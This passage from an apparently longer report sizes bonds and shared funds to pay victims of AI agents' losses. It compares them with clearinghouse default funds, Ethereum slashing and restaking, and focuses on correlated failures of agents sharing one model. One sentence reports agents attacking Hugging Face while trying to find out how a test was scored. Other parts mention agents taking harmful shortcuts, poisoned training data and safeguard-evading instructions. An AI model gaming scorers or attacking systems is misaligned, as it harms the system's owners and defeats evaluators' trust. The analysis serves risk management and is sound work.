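If all 1,000 agents run on Model A, the largest group includes every agent. Under Cover 1 by group, the fund must hold 5,000 to cover that group's failure, so each owner has to contribute 5 in addition to the bond of 10. The total is 15 per agent, the same as if each owner had posted full collateral and there were no fund.

A smaller fund would cost less only because it left some of the victims' losses unpaid. If the guarantor collected 3 per agent and all the agents failed, the bonds and the fund would pay 13,000 of the 15,000 in losses. There would be no surviving owners to cover the rest, refill the fund or take over the failed agents' work.

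Outside money can change who pays. If the developer posted 1,000, owners could pay 4 each instead of 5, but the scheme would still need 15,000 in total.

This result depends on all the agents failing. If some event affected only 20% of them, as in AISI's Mythos 5 runs, a fund of 1,000 would cover the losses beyond the bonds. Pooling would then cut the extra charge from 5 to 1 per agent. The guarantor would need good evidence that the other 80% would not fail from any likely cause.

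### Why a percentile stops working

If a guarantor with one model group keeps the percentile method and uses a high correlation, the size of the fund depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of failure. The table shows the 99.9th-percentile fund for the same 1,000 agents.

| Each agent's chance of failure | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 140 | 640 | 80 |
| 0.1% | 240 | 1,540 | 2,190 |
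| 0.2% | 390 | 2,840 | 4,880 |
| 1% | 1,120 | 4,860 | 5,000 |

With ρ at 0.3, doubling the chance of failure from 0.05% to 0.1% increases the fund by about 70%. With ρ at 0.99, the same change makes it more than 25 times as large. If ρ were exactly 1, either all the agents would fail or none would, so the 99.9th percentile would be zero for any chance of failure below 0.1% and 5,000 for any chance above it.

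No realistic record would be long enough to show whether a model's chance of joint failure is above or below that threshold. With week-long periods, a 0.2% chance would mean one joint failure about every ten years on average, and a 0.05% chance would mean one about every 38 years. Developers replace their models far more often than that.

The required fund can also jump when ρ isn't close to 1. Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of failing, and 10% of failures come from common causes that bring down 90% of the copies. A common cause then occurs in about 0.11% of periods, so the 99.9th percentile falls among those periods and the fund has to be about 4,450. If common causes produced 8% of failures, they would occur in about 0.09% of periods, and the fund would have to be only about 110. In the first case, the correlation between two copies' failures is only about 0.09. The large-pool formula,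 adjusted to match that correlation, gives a fund of about 1,700, which is far from either figure.

Nagaraj and Lee use a measure that doesn't jump in this way. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst periods, such as the worst 0.1%. They consider a shock that costs every agent M and occurs with probability s, where s is no larger than the share of periods being averaged, 1 − τ. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

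M × s ÷ (1 − τ) + the average separate loss.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula, so adding agents doesn't dilute the shock. With M at 5, s at 0.05% and 1 − τ at 0.1%, the first term is 2.5 per agent, or 2,500 for the whole scheme. If s were 0.04%, it would be 2,000. The measure therefore changes gradually with small errors in estimating s. But the common loss is either zero or 5,000, so a fund of 2,500 would either go unused or cover half of what the victims needed.

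Sizing the fund to a named scenario avoids both problems. The guarantor could require the fund to survive a faulty update that makes 90% of the agents in the largest model group cause their stressed loss. With 600 agents in that group, the fund would need 2,700, however likely such an update is. Others could use tests and incident records to dispute the 90% or the loss of 15, but nobody could check a claim that the event happens once in 38 years.

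The guarantor still has to decide what counts as extreme but plausible, with less information than a clearinghouse has. A failure in a widely used model has "no obvious severity scale", according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026), which examines why insurers find such failures hard to price.

### Changing the loss per agent

The bond absorbs the first part of each loss, so a small error in the stressed loss has a large effect on the fund. The table uses the 600, 300 and 100 split and Cover 1 by group.

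| Stressed loss per agent | Left after the bond of 10 | Fund | Bond and contribution per agent | Full collateral per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1,200 | 11.2 | 12 |
| 15 | 5 | 3,000 | 13 | 15 |
| 20 | 10 | 6,000 | 16 | 20 |
| 30 | 20 | 12,000 | 22 | 30 |

If the guarantor expects a loss of 15 per agent and the actual loss is 20, the fund covers only half of what Model A's failed agents owe beyond their bonds. The loss per agent is a third larger than expected, but the amount the fund must cover is twice as large.

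The saving from pooling also rises with the loss per agent, from 0.8 to 8 in the table. It can't exceed 40% of full collateral, because the largest group holds 60% of the agents and the fund has to cover that group. Reaching 40% would mean having no bonds, which would leave owners little reason to be careful.

One agent with unusually wide powers could add more uncovered loss than a whole group of other agents. If a single agent on Model C could cause a loss of 4,000, its group's uncovered loss would rise from 500 to 4,485, more than Model A's 3,000. A guarantor could require a much larger bond for that agent or limit what it may do. Baxi's caps on individual agents would be useful because the group calculation is only as reliable as the limit on each agent's loss.

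Owners could also weaken the bonds by pledging the same money more than once. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (Zhang, Cho and Marmolejo-Cossío, 2026) studies this practice in blockchain services, where one deposit can back several commitments and the depositor can lose it if any of them fails. Suppose 200 owners each run three agents on Model A and pledge one bond of 10 for all three. If the model fails, the losses are still 9,000, but the bonds cover only 2,000, so the fund has to cover 7,000 instead of 3,000. In the paper's simulation with strongly linked failures, loosening the limit on reuse raised rewards to 2.5 times their earlier level and the average loss in the worst 1% of cases to 3.8 times its earlier level.

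Their formula for the variance of the total claims also shows why adding more agents doesn't help. If each failure forfeits the whole commitment, the variance is

p(1 − p) × G² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H],

where G is the total amount pledged, H measures how concentrated it is, and ρ is now the correlation between the failures themselves. For equal agents, H is one divided by their number. With ρ at 0.05 and G fixed, the part in square brackets is 0.051 for 1,000 agents and 0.050 for a million.

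### Changing the number of models

Adding models does help, provided that agents spread out among them. The table keeps the bond at 10 and the stressed loss at 15.

| How the 1,000 agents divide | Cover 1 by group | Cover 2 by group | Bond and contribution per agent, Cover 1 | The same, Cover 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5,000 | 5,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Two models, 500 each | 2,500 | 5,000 | 12.5 | 15 |
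| Three models: 600, 300 and 100 | 3,000 | 4,500 | 13 | 14.5 |
| Four models, 250 each | 1,250 | 2,500 | 11.25 | 12.5 |
| Ten models, 100 each | 500 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 11 |

The size of the largest groups of agents sharing a model matters more than the number of models. Agents split evenly between two models need a smaller Cover 1 fund than agents spread over three models, one of which has 60% of them. Under Cover 2, pooling saves nothing until at least three models are in use.

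The current market is closer to the top of the table than the bottom. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80%. If a scheme's agents were divided among developers in the same proportions as the market, and the guarantor grouped them by developer, the two largest groups would contain at least 53% of the agents. Cover 2 would then need at least 2,670, or 53% of cover-all.

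*Underwriting the Agent Economy* also gives two reasons why grouping by developer may be too cautious. Developers maintain several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application builders keep a backup with another developer. If Model A were two families that failed separately, one with 350 agents and the other with 250, Cover 1 would fall from 3,000 to 1,750. A backup helps if the model goes offline, but it doesn't undo a payment an agent has already made, and switching to it moves agents into another group just when the fund may be empty.

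Some failures can affect models from more than one developer. The same proposal lists poisoned training data, instructions that get past many models' safeguards, and flaws in the protocols that most agents use to connect to other software. If Models B and C both depended on one flawed component, their agents would form a single group of 400. Cover 1 would stay at 3,000, but Cover 2 would rise from 4,500 to 5,000.

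Agents on different models can also influence one another. Nagaraj and Lee model agents that each take on a fraction λ of the average harm their peers cause, which multiplies the average harm across the fleet by 1 ÷ (1 − λ). If λ is one half, a common shock does twice as much damage. They also show that agents on different models can acquire a common risk if they defer to each other more under stress. A guarantor would have to put agents that regularly act on each other's messages into one group, even if they run on different models. If most agents in a scheme trade with each other, that could leave a single group again.

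## Do any existing bonds grow when many fail at once?

The 1,000-agent scheme keeps every bond at $10,000 and covers the rest of the loss from a shared fund. A guarantor could instead make each owner's loss depend on how many other agents fail at about the same time. Ethereum, the blockchain behind the currency ETH, already applies such a rule to the computers that confirm its transactions.

These computers are called validators, and their owners post a stake of at least 32 ETH for each one. If a validator signs contradictory messages, such as votes for two conflicting versions of the transaction record, the network takes part or all of its stake, a penalty called slashing. The cause is usually a mistake, such as starting a backup copy of a validator while the original is still running. But a bug in a widely used program could make thousands of validators sign contradictory messages on the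 same day.

### Ethereum's correlation penalty

A slashed validator pays in two stages. Under Ethereum's *Electra* specification, it loses 1/4,096 of its stake at once, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. About 18 days later it pays a correlation penalty of

min(B, 3 × S × B ÷ T),

where B is the validator's stake, S is all the stake slashed in the 18 days before and after its own slashing, and T is the total stake of all active validators. The validator can't withdraw its money in the meantime. eth2book's *Part 3*, a technical guide to Ethereum, explains that the network keeps the stake locked so that it can take a much larger amount once it knows how many others were slashed.

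The table assumes a total stake of 30 million ETH, held by validators with 32 ETH each.

| Share of all stake slashed in the window | Validators slashed | Correlation penalty for each | Total correlation penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 940 | 0.096 ETH (0.3% of its stake) | 90 ETH |
| 10% | about 94,000 | 9.6 ETH (30%) | 900,000 ETH |
| One third | about 312,500 | 32 ETH (100%) | 10 million ETH |

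From the first row to the second, the slashed stake grows 100 times and the total penalty grows 10,000 times. Once the slashed share exceeds one third of total stake, the penalty for each validator can't rise further.

The multiplier of 3 determines where that limit falls. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, it started at 1 and rose in two steps because the designers wanted to punish mistakes less harshly while operators were still learning. Ethereum's *beacon chain* specification for the Bellatrix upgrade calls 3 the final value. Fulu, the only stable upgrade Ethereum lists since Electra, left the formula unchanged.

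### What mass slashings have cost

Slashings have been far too small to test the formula. The staking company Kiln's *Modelling correlated slashing risks on Ethereum*, written when about 660,000 validators were active, puts the largest slashing up to then at 75 validators. None of the 75 would have paid a correlation penalty, because the rules then rounded it down to whole ETH. A validator with 32 ETH paid no such penalty unless about 1% of all stake was slashed in the window.

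The 75 validators did pay the initial penalty. Rated, a company that publishes data on validators, puts that penalty at 0.25 to 1 ETH before Electra, depending on the upgrade in force, so the validators together lost about 19 to 75 ETH of their 2,400 ETH. A larger slashing may have happened since Kiln wrote.

Electra removed the rounding, so even small groups now pay something. If 75 of 660,000 validators with 32 ETH each were slashed today, each would lose about 0.011 ETH to the correlation penalty. Electra also cut the initial penalty for a validator of that size from 1 ETH to 0.008 ETH. The same upgrade let a single validator hold up to 2,048 ETH, and at the old rate of 1/32, the largest would have lost 64 ETH for one mistake. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* discusses ways to reduce that risk while still punishing large validators.

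A slashed validator also pays for the duties it can't perform during the 36 days before it can leave, which Kiln put at about 0.07 ETH. A validator slashed alone now loses about 0.08 ETH in total, or 0.25% of its stake, compared with just over 1 ETH before Electra. Nearly all of a validator's potential loss from slashing therefore depends on many others being slashed at the same time.

### How the penalty differs from a default fund

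When a clearing member fails, the default waterfall passes any losses that the member's own money can't cover to the clearinghouse and the surviving members. Ethereum's penalty falls only on the validators that broke the rules. It also can't exceed what they have already posted, so nobody has to raise money in a crisis.

However, the network deducts the ETH from the validator's balance without paying it to anyone who lost money. It issues a small reward, 1/4,096 of the validator's stake, to whoever reports the violation.

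Ethereum punishes lone violations lightly and mass violations as heavily as it can because the harm depends on how much stake is involved. One validator that votes for two conflicting records does almost no harm, but validators with a third of the stake could make the network accept both records as final. By contrast, an agent that sends a payment to the wrong account costs its victim the same amount whether or not other agents fail that day.

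Ethereum's formula would therefore work badly for compensating victims of AI agents. If one of the 1,000 agents failed alone, it would forfeit only 0.3% of its bond, or $30, although its victim had lost $15,000. If all 600 agents on Model A failed, each would forfeit its entire $10,000 bond, leaving $5,000 of its victim's loss unpaid. Owners forfeit a larger share of each bond when many agents fail together, but the bond stays the same size.

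The formula does give operators a reason to avoid popular software. If a bug gets every validator that uses a program slashed, each operator loses 15% of its stake when the program runs 5% of all stake, and everything when it runs a third or more. The incentive disappears above a third, because an operator would lose as much with a program that runs 35% of all stake as with one that runs 60%. A scheme for agents would have the same problem if more than one model had over a third of the agents, or if owners could choose only between two large models.

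It isn't clear whether operators respond to the incentive. Kiln, a staking company, has modeled the risk, but its model isn't evidence that any operator has switched software because of it. No operator in Kiln's account had lost its stake in a mass slashing, so the threat is based on a formula rather than experience.

### One stake behind several services

In restaking, owners of ETH that already secures Ethereum also pledge it to other services, such as a bridge between blockchains. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the risk that several services fail together from the risk that a single pool of money backs several promises.

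The agent calculation used their variance formula for commitments forfeited in full. The general version is

α² × p(1 − p) × G² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) × H].

The new symbol, α, is the share of a commitment that the staker loses when it fails. As before, p is the chance of failure, G is the total committed, H measures concentration (the sum of the squared shares of G) and ρ is the correlation between failures.

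With unique stake, the staker divides its money among the services, so G stays equal to the money it has. As the staker adds services, H falls and the variance drops toward a floor set by ρ. With fully shared stake, the whole stake backs every service, so ten services make G ten times as large and the variance 100 times as large as with unique stake. The table shows the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of claims on a $100 stake if each commitment has a 1% chance of failing and a failure forfeits the whole commitment.

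| Services | Unique stake, ρ = 0 | Unique stake, ρ = 0.2 | Shared stake, ρ = 0 | Shared stake, ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 10 | $3.1 | $5.3 | $31 | $53 |
| 100 | $1.0 | $4.5 | $99 | $454 |

Sharing the stake is risky even if failures are unrelated, and much riskier if they are correlated. If ten services share the $100 and all fail together, their claims total $1,000, and an equal split would pay each ten cents on the dollar. With unique stake, each service would have a claim of only $10 but would receive it in full. EigenLayer, a large restaking system, now has a unique-stake design in which only one service can take any given part of the stake. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the services independent, since they may still rely on the same software or cloud provider.

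Competition adds to the risk. Zhang and colleagues simulated four pools of stake competing for fixed rewards. The pools committed 23% more than a planner maximising their combined payoffs would have chosen, and their average claims in the worst 1% of cases were 26% higher. Each pool considers the risk to its own stake but not how its claims add to the other pools' when they fail together.

Zhang and colleagues therefore derive a charge to correct this. Part of it depends on how much a pool's claims tend to rise together with those of all the other pools (their covariance). If agents had equal bonds and failures were linked only within each model group, that part would be proportional to the number of other agents on the same model. An owner on Model A, with 599 others, would pay about six times as much for this part as an owner on Model C, with 99. Unlike Ethereum's penalty, the charge doesn't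 level off at a third, and owners would pay it before anything failed.

The charge requires an estimate of how strongly failures are linked, and an estimate based on scarce data could do more harm than good. In one simulation, a stake allocation based on 250 observations of past failures could turn out worse than one that ignored correlation. With 5,000 observations it was much better. Where failures are rare, Zhang and colleagues recommend grouping commitments by what they visibly share, such as an operator or a program, and testing a range of scenarios. All their results come from invented data, so they show how the mechanisms work but not how large the effects are in practice.

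### Bonds and escrow for AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would have agents, or the firms that run them, put up money. They base the amount on the job or on the agent's own conduct, and none appears to charge an agent more for sharing a model with many others.

Hua and colleagues distinguish jobs that risk only the agent's fee from jobs that also risk the customer's money. If an agent prepares a slide deck, a third party holds the fee in escrow until someone has checked the work. If an agent trades with the customer's money, escrow isn't enough because the loss can happen before anyone checks the result, so the standard adds an underwriter and collateral from the provider. An underwriter could charge more for a popular model, but the standard doesn't require it.

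Baxi bases an agent's limit on its lowest score across three kinds of test. An agent that delegates work is liable for the other agent's violations. Any change to a model's weights cancels the agent's certificate until the agent passes the tests again. This last rule could stop a faulty update from reaching every copy of a shared model before anyone had tested it, but it would not raise the cost of a shared model.

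In *AgentCity* (2026), an agent whose fault aborts a mission loses its whole stake by default, and the minimum stake accounts for how likely agents are to collude. If three agents do the same task and the majority's result stands, two that collude always outvote the honest one, so they are never caught. Two copies of one model could also outvote a third agent by making the same mistake, which a stake based on the motive to collude wouldn't account for.

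Another proposal, *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026), uses restaked money to back operators that run AI models for customers, and raises the penalty for cheating if an operator's record is suspicious. But operators with clean records could still fail together because of a shared fault. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) analyses how the size of a stake affects an agent's temptation to cheat, which is a separate question from joint failure.

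In *BE-CTDE* (2026), a design for groups of learning agents, the survivors profit from others' failures, whereas members of a default fund lose more as more of the others fail. An agent flagged for misbehaviour loses a fixed stake. The system destroys part of the money and divides the rest among the unflagged agents. If 100 agents each stake $10 and half of the forfeited money is divided this way, each unflagged agent gets about $0.56 when ten are flagged and $2.14 when 30 are, provided the design's limit on flags allows that many.

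Two works treat a shared model as a danger in its own right. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* classifies reliance on a few model developers as a single point of failure, along with reliance on the three cloud companies that provide about 60% of the computing that agents run on. Nagaraj and Lee calculate a higher requirement per agent when a fleet shares one model, but it is mainly a requirement for safeguards. They argue that only prevention works against irreversible harm, and recommend limiting dependence on any one model in advance. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) lists the correlated failure of agents as an open research question.

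A guarantor could combine parts of these proposals by using Baxi's register of model fingerprints to charge each owner in proportion to the size of its model group, as the covariance charge implies. To collect the $3 million Cover 1 fund in the agent example, it would charge about $3,910 per agent on Model A, $1,960 on Model B and $650 on Model C, instead of $3,000 each. If all of Model A's agents then failed, the surviving owners would lose about $650,000 instead of $1.2 million. Owners on Model A would still have a reason to join because they would post less than full collateral, and they would save money by moving to a model with fewer agents.

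## Where does the comparison break down?

Charging owners by the size of their model group can divide the cost of a joint failure more fairly, but an agent that causes a loss still differs from a clearing member that can't pay in several ways, most of which weaken a shared fund.

### A cleared loss is somebody else's gain

When oil rose to $93 in the Broker B example, the sellers of 100 million barrels lost $1,000 million and the buyers gained the same amount. Gains and losses match for every cleared contract at every price, so no price move can make all the members lose on their cleared trades. If 30 members hold equal positions in a single contract, 15 are buyers and 15 are sellers, so even the worst move hurts only 15 of them. The members who gain can most easily pay assessments and bid for the positions of failed members. As a last resort, the clearinghouse can also reduce what it owes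 them.

An agent that pays $15,000 to the wrong account creates no gain for another agent's owner. If 1,000 agents run on one model, a single event could make all of them cause losses. The guarantor owes money only to the victims, so its equivalent of a clearinghouse reducing members' gains would be to pay the victims less.

However, many pools work without offsetting gains. Fire insurers pay for burnt houses with the premiums of people whose houses didn't burn.

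A clearinghouse's balanced book protects it less than it seems to. In Murphy and Nahai-Williamson's four-member example, every member leaves a loss in scenario 3. Gains and losses in a balanced book are equal, so somebody else must have gained as much, such as clients whose profits are left out of the calculation. Members can also fail because of loans and investments outside the clearinghouse. But the balance limits joint losses on cleared trades however strongly members are linked. An agent scheme can get a similar limit only by spreading its agents across models that fail separately.

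### Running out of money, or choosing to cause harm

A clearing member usually defaults because it can't pay, but an agent may cause a loss even when its owner has plenty of money, either because it takes a harmful shortcut or because its owner tells it to.

The fund pays the victims, but it takes nothing from an owner who steals beyond what that owner has already posted. In the scheme with 600, 300 and 100 agents on three models, each owner has $13,000 at stake. An owner who has an agent divert a $15,000 payment to the owner's own account forfeits $13,000 and comes out $2,000 ahead. If all 600 owners on Model A did this, they would take $9 million, forfeit $7.8 million and keep $1.2 million, the amount the owners of the other 400 agents had paid into the fund. If each owner had posted the full $15,000 as collateral, the theft would earn nothing.

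Clearing members can also gamble with other members' money, and clearinghouses respond by asking for more margin. A guarantor could similarly limit what each agent may pay out before a person checks its work. A limit of $13,000 would make the theft unprofitable. A dishonest owner is also easier to pursue than a bankrupt member in one respect, because the owner may still have the money.

These remedies work when the bond's owner makes the decisions. An AI agent doesn't own its bond, and nothing in the scheme ensures that the owner's loss affects what the agent does. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored. A large bond might have given OpenAI a stronger reason to isolate them, but there is no evidence that it would have changed their behaviour.

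### Survivors on the same model

When a clearing member fails, the survivors refill the fund and take over its contracts, but when a shared model fails, the sensible response may be to switch it off for everyone, including owners whose agents have done nothing wrong. Owners can also lose a model for reasons unrelated to any claim on the fund. In slides published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, the economist Brunnermeier cites the June 2026 withdrawal of Mythos, an Anthropic model, as an example of AI dependency, which he treats as a systemic risk that should be stress-tested.

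The owners hold the money, though, not the agents, so a shop whose purchasing agent is offline can still pay what it owes the fund, unless it earns its income through the agent. When the owners on Model A left the scheme in the earlier example, refilling the fund cost each of the 400 remaining owners $3,750. If 100 of them couldn't pay, the other 300 would each have to pay $5,000 to raise the same amount.

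A guarantor with the right to suspend agents could also prevent new losses within minutes, whereas a clearinghouse can't stop the price of oil from rising. The guarantor might then not need anyone to take over the failed agents' work.

Stopping agents suddenly creates its own risks. An agent might have sold one currency without yet buying another, or cancelled one supplier before ordering from the next. The owner of a half-finished currency trade faces the same risk as a clearinghouse with a failed member's contracts, because the price can move before anyone completes the trade. Staff, or agents on a model that still works, would have to finish these jobs.

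### Little history, and attackers who choose the scenario

There is a long record of price shocks, but Nagaraj and Lee point out that an AI fleet's entire history may contain one fleet-wide failure or none, so the most important number, the chance of a joint failure, is the hardest to estimate. Even if a model runs for 104 weeks without a joint failure, the usual 95% upper confidence limit on the weekly chance of one is 2.8%, or about one and a half joint failures a year.

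Unlike price shocks, attackers also respond to how many agents share a model. Nagaraj and Lee treat accidents, such as a bad update, as random shocks, but model an attacker as someone who compares the gain from an attack with its cost. Suppose that breaking into Model A costs $1 million however many agents use it, and yields $2,000 from each agent. The attack loses money against 400 agents and makes $200,000 against 600. New agents therefore make an attack more likely and more damaging. When the gain grows with the number of agents and the cost doesn't, the average loss per agent in the worst periods rises as agents join, up to a ceiling.

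Past incidents may be misleading for the same reason. Attackers who want money tend to pick easy, separate targets, while the rare attacker who wants disruption has more reason to strike the shared model. A record made up mostly of attacks for money is weak evidence about attacks meant to disrupt.

Better detection doesn't necessarily help. In one illustration, spending more on detection raised the share of attackers' effort going into undetectable methods from 14% to nearly 100%, and the harm from those methods more than doubled. This assumes that attackers spend the same effort whatever the defences, when some would probably give up.

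A guarantor can know the largest possible loss better than a clearinghouse can, because an owner can cap what an agent may spend, while nobody can cap the price of oil. If each of 600 agents can pay out at most $15,000 before someone checks, an attacker who controls all of them can take at most $9 million. The guarantor can calculate that limit without historical data.

The cap has to hold during an attack, which may activate permissions that an agent has but rarely uses. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation of a single agent, an attack makes harmful actions more likely and harder to undo, and at the same time increases the amount the agent can reach. Multiplying the three averages therefore understates the expected loss, giving $838 per session when the simulated figure is $1,775. Attacks affect 3% of sessions but account for 98% of the worst 1%.

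### Why agent risk has no equivalent of capital

Banks hold capital, money that absorbs losses larger than expected. According to Nagaraj and Lee, this works because a bank's losses are all in money, any dollar of capital can offset any dollar of loss, and a later payment can make up for a loss. They argue that harm caused by AI agents has none of these features.

A single agent session might expose customer records, send money to the wrong place and break a regulation. No agreed rate converts an exposed record into dollars, so any rate chosen involves a value judgement that the final figure hides. Protection also comes from controls such as human review, the ability to undo actions, and limits on permissions, which are only partly interchangeable. Each control also helps less as an institution adds more of it. In one simulation study, an extra unit of review cut the 99th-percentile loss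 by $4,056 when there was almost no review, and by $589 when there was already a lot. The study therefore replaces the single capital figure with the set of all combinations of controls that keep each kind of harm within its limit.

Their strongest argument concerns harm that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent can take irreversible actions that cost at least $50,000 each, and it takes one in 0.59% of sessions under the worst attack considered. The average loss in the worst 1% of sessions is then at least 59% of $50,000, or about $30,000. If the institution's limit is $2,500, reviewing sessions afterward and undoing other actions cannot bring the loss within it. The institution has to prevent the irreversible action itself, for example by sending large transfers through a separate process that no agent controls. In their example, the cheapest acceptable combination of controls prevents 99%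 of the irreversible actions.

All of this assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action before it happens, and Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that the result weakens if it can. They calculate that the lowest achievable loss in the example is about $148,000, because many of the actions cost far more than $50,000. Review would have to stop more than 98% of these actions to bring the loss below $2,500. In a separate simulation, reviewers stop some irreversible actions, but about 6.6 in every 10,000 sessions still end in catastrophe, or 660 a year at a million sessions a year.

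The argument against reserves is too broad for a guarantor's purposes, though. Nagaraj and Lee count an irrevocable payment as irreversible harm. A reserve can't recall the transfer, but a fund can pay the victim the same amount, and someone repaid the $80,000 an agent misdirected has mostly lost time. Their limit applies to harm before any compensation, and their three controls don't include a fund that pays victims. Their case is much stronger for stolen data or an injured patient. A court may award damages for either, and a bond would help ensure that the money is there, but the money wouldn't restore the patient's health or make the data private again. A scheme could therefore use bonds for financial losses and strict limits on permissions for other harms.

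### A risk that more agents don't dilute

Nagaraj and Lee's formula in the earlier fund calculation had no term for the number of agents because agents' separate losses average out to their mean in a large fleet. The loss from a shared shock is the same for every agent, so it does not average out.

In their example, a shock strikes in 3% of periods and costs every agent 1 unit, and each agent's separate harm averages 0.15. The average harm per agent over all periods is 0.18. In the worst 5% of periods, a shock occurs three times out of five, so the average is 0.6 plus 0.15, or 0.75. A simulation with up to 2,048 agents settled at 0.752. Without the shock, the figure fell toward 0.15 as the fleet grew. The money a bond scheme needs per agent would therefore fall as the first owners joined and then level off.

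They apply the same method to irreversible actions. Suppose 1% of agents take such an action in an ordinary period, and 50% of the exposed agents do in a shock. The table shows the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of periods, calculated with their formula, as a share of the loss if every agent took the action.

| Agents exposed to the shock | Share of the extra risk that prevention removes | Average loss in the worst 5% of periods |
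|---|---|---|
| All | None | 30% |
| Half | None | 16% |
| All | Half | 16% |
| Half | Half | 8% |
| All | All of it | 1% |

Halving the number of exposed agents is exactly as effective as halving the extra risk for each. An owner could halve the number exposed by giving a new version of a model to half of the agents and updating the others later. Neither adding agents nor detecting the actions afterwards changes any figure in the table.

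Messages between agents can undo some of the benefit, because exposure spreads if one agent can persuade another to act. If 10% of agents are exposed at first and each passes the exposure to an average of 0.5 others, about 18% end up exposed. If each passes it to an average of 1.2 others, about 51% do. Limiting which agents may contact each other would therefore help, even when they run on different models.

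The views in the paper are Nagaraj and Lee's own, not the Federal Reserve's. The mathematics holds for very large fleets and assumes that the separate harms are unrelated. The 0.75 figure also depends on the share of agents a shock reaches, which ranged from about 20% to about 90% in the evidence on copies of one model. Nagaraj and Lee assume that detection comes too late for irreversible actions, so the table can't be evidence that it does.

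Nagaraj and Lee use illustrative numbers, none of them estimated from a real deployment. Their simulations check the formulas but don't measure how often real agents fail. Nagaraj and Lee call estimating these quantities the central open problem. Total losses alone can't show whether agents failed together because they shared a flaw, because one compromised another, or because they copied each other.

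### What carries over

A guarantor can test its fund against named scenarios, as a clearinghouse does. Nagaraj and Lee also recommend reverse stress tests, which look for losses that would use up the whole fund. The $3 million fund in the earlier example would be used up if 600 agents each lost more than $15,000, or if 300 agents each lost more than $20,000. Model B has 300 agents, so a guarantor would want to know whether any of them could lose more than $20,000.

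Clearinghouses treat companies in the same group as one member, and a guarantor can likewise treat agents with shared dependencies as one agent. Nagaraj and Lee recommend a register that records each agent's model, prompts, tools and login credentials.

Extra charges for concentration also carry over. Nagaraj and Lee note that European and UK rules on critical suppliers require firms to assess how much they depend on one supplier. They argue for caps, or for a charge that rises with concentration, like the surcharge on the largest global banks. They reason that each new user of a shared model makes it a more attractive target, which raises the risk for every other user.

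Similarly, owners have too little incentive to invest in prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. In a simulated network of 200 firms, requiring each to invest what would be best for the whole network cut the expected harm by 39%. The result depends on invented links between the firms.

A scheme could hold rehearsals, as clearinghouses do for the failure of a shared member. It might switch off Model A for an hour on an announced date and check whether owners could finish their work another way, then process some test claims and collect a small payment from every owner. This would also be a simple test of the dependence that Brunnermeier worries about.

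Murphy and Nahai-Williamson's recommendation that clearinghouses publish cover-all alongside Cover 2 would be especially useful here. A scheme with the three model groups could claim to meet Cover 2 with a fund of $10,000 if it counted individual agents, or $4.5 million if it counted model groups. Readers who also saw the cover-all figure of $5 million could tell which count the scheme had used.

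### Who could take the survivors' place

The model's developer can find the fault, withdraw the model and see which agents used it. The developer would have to post its stake in advance, as in the fund calculation, and in assets whose value doesn't depend on its own success.

Several developers could instead share a fund. If three contributed $1 million each and one developer's model failed, the other two would pay up to $2 million of the losses. They would probably want to inspect each other's safety tests first, but competitors may refuse. They would also need evidence that their models don't share a flaw.

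Operators, the firms that run agents for themselves or for customers, are the closest equivalent to a clearinghouse's surviving members. They have income from other business, and some have staff who could finish the failed agents' work. To be useful, they would need spare capacity on a different model, cash they could raise within days, and a cap on what the scheme could charge them. They would also need to know which models the other operators use to judge the risk they share.

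Insurers can spread the cost of a joint failure further because they also collect premiums for losses that a faulty model doesn't cause, such as fires and shipwrecks, and those premiums could help pay for it. An insurer would need to add up its exposure to each model across all its policies and limit the total. If each agent's uncovered loss were $5,000, a joint failure of 600 agents would cost $3 million, which a large insurer could easily pay, but a failure of ten million agents would cost $50 billion.

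Insurers would also need better loss data and clearer policies. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. It adds that standard policies leave significant gaps in cover. The lawsuit count shows growing demand for insurance, but not how large the losses are or how many came from one model.

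Of the possible payers, only the state could cover a very large failure without collecting the money first, because it can borrow afterwards. Hong Kong's government helped finance the rescue of the futures exchange in 1987. To do the same for AI agents, a government would need legal authority to pay, a published list of the losses it would cover, and the power to recover the cost from developers and operators later.

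A government that covered these losses would also need authority over the models themselves. US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026, and American Banker reports that the new version excludes generative and agentic AI. Nagaraj and Lee want regulators to supervise the developers of widely shared models as critical suppliers, which they say no country does yet. Without such powers, a government would be paying for risks it couldn't reduce, and developers and owners who expected a rescue would have less reason to put up their own money.
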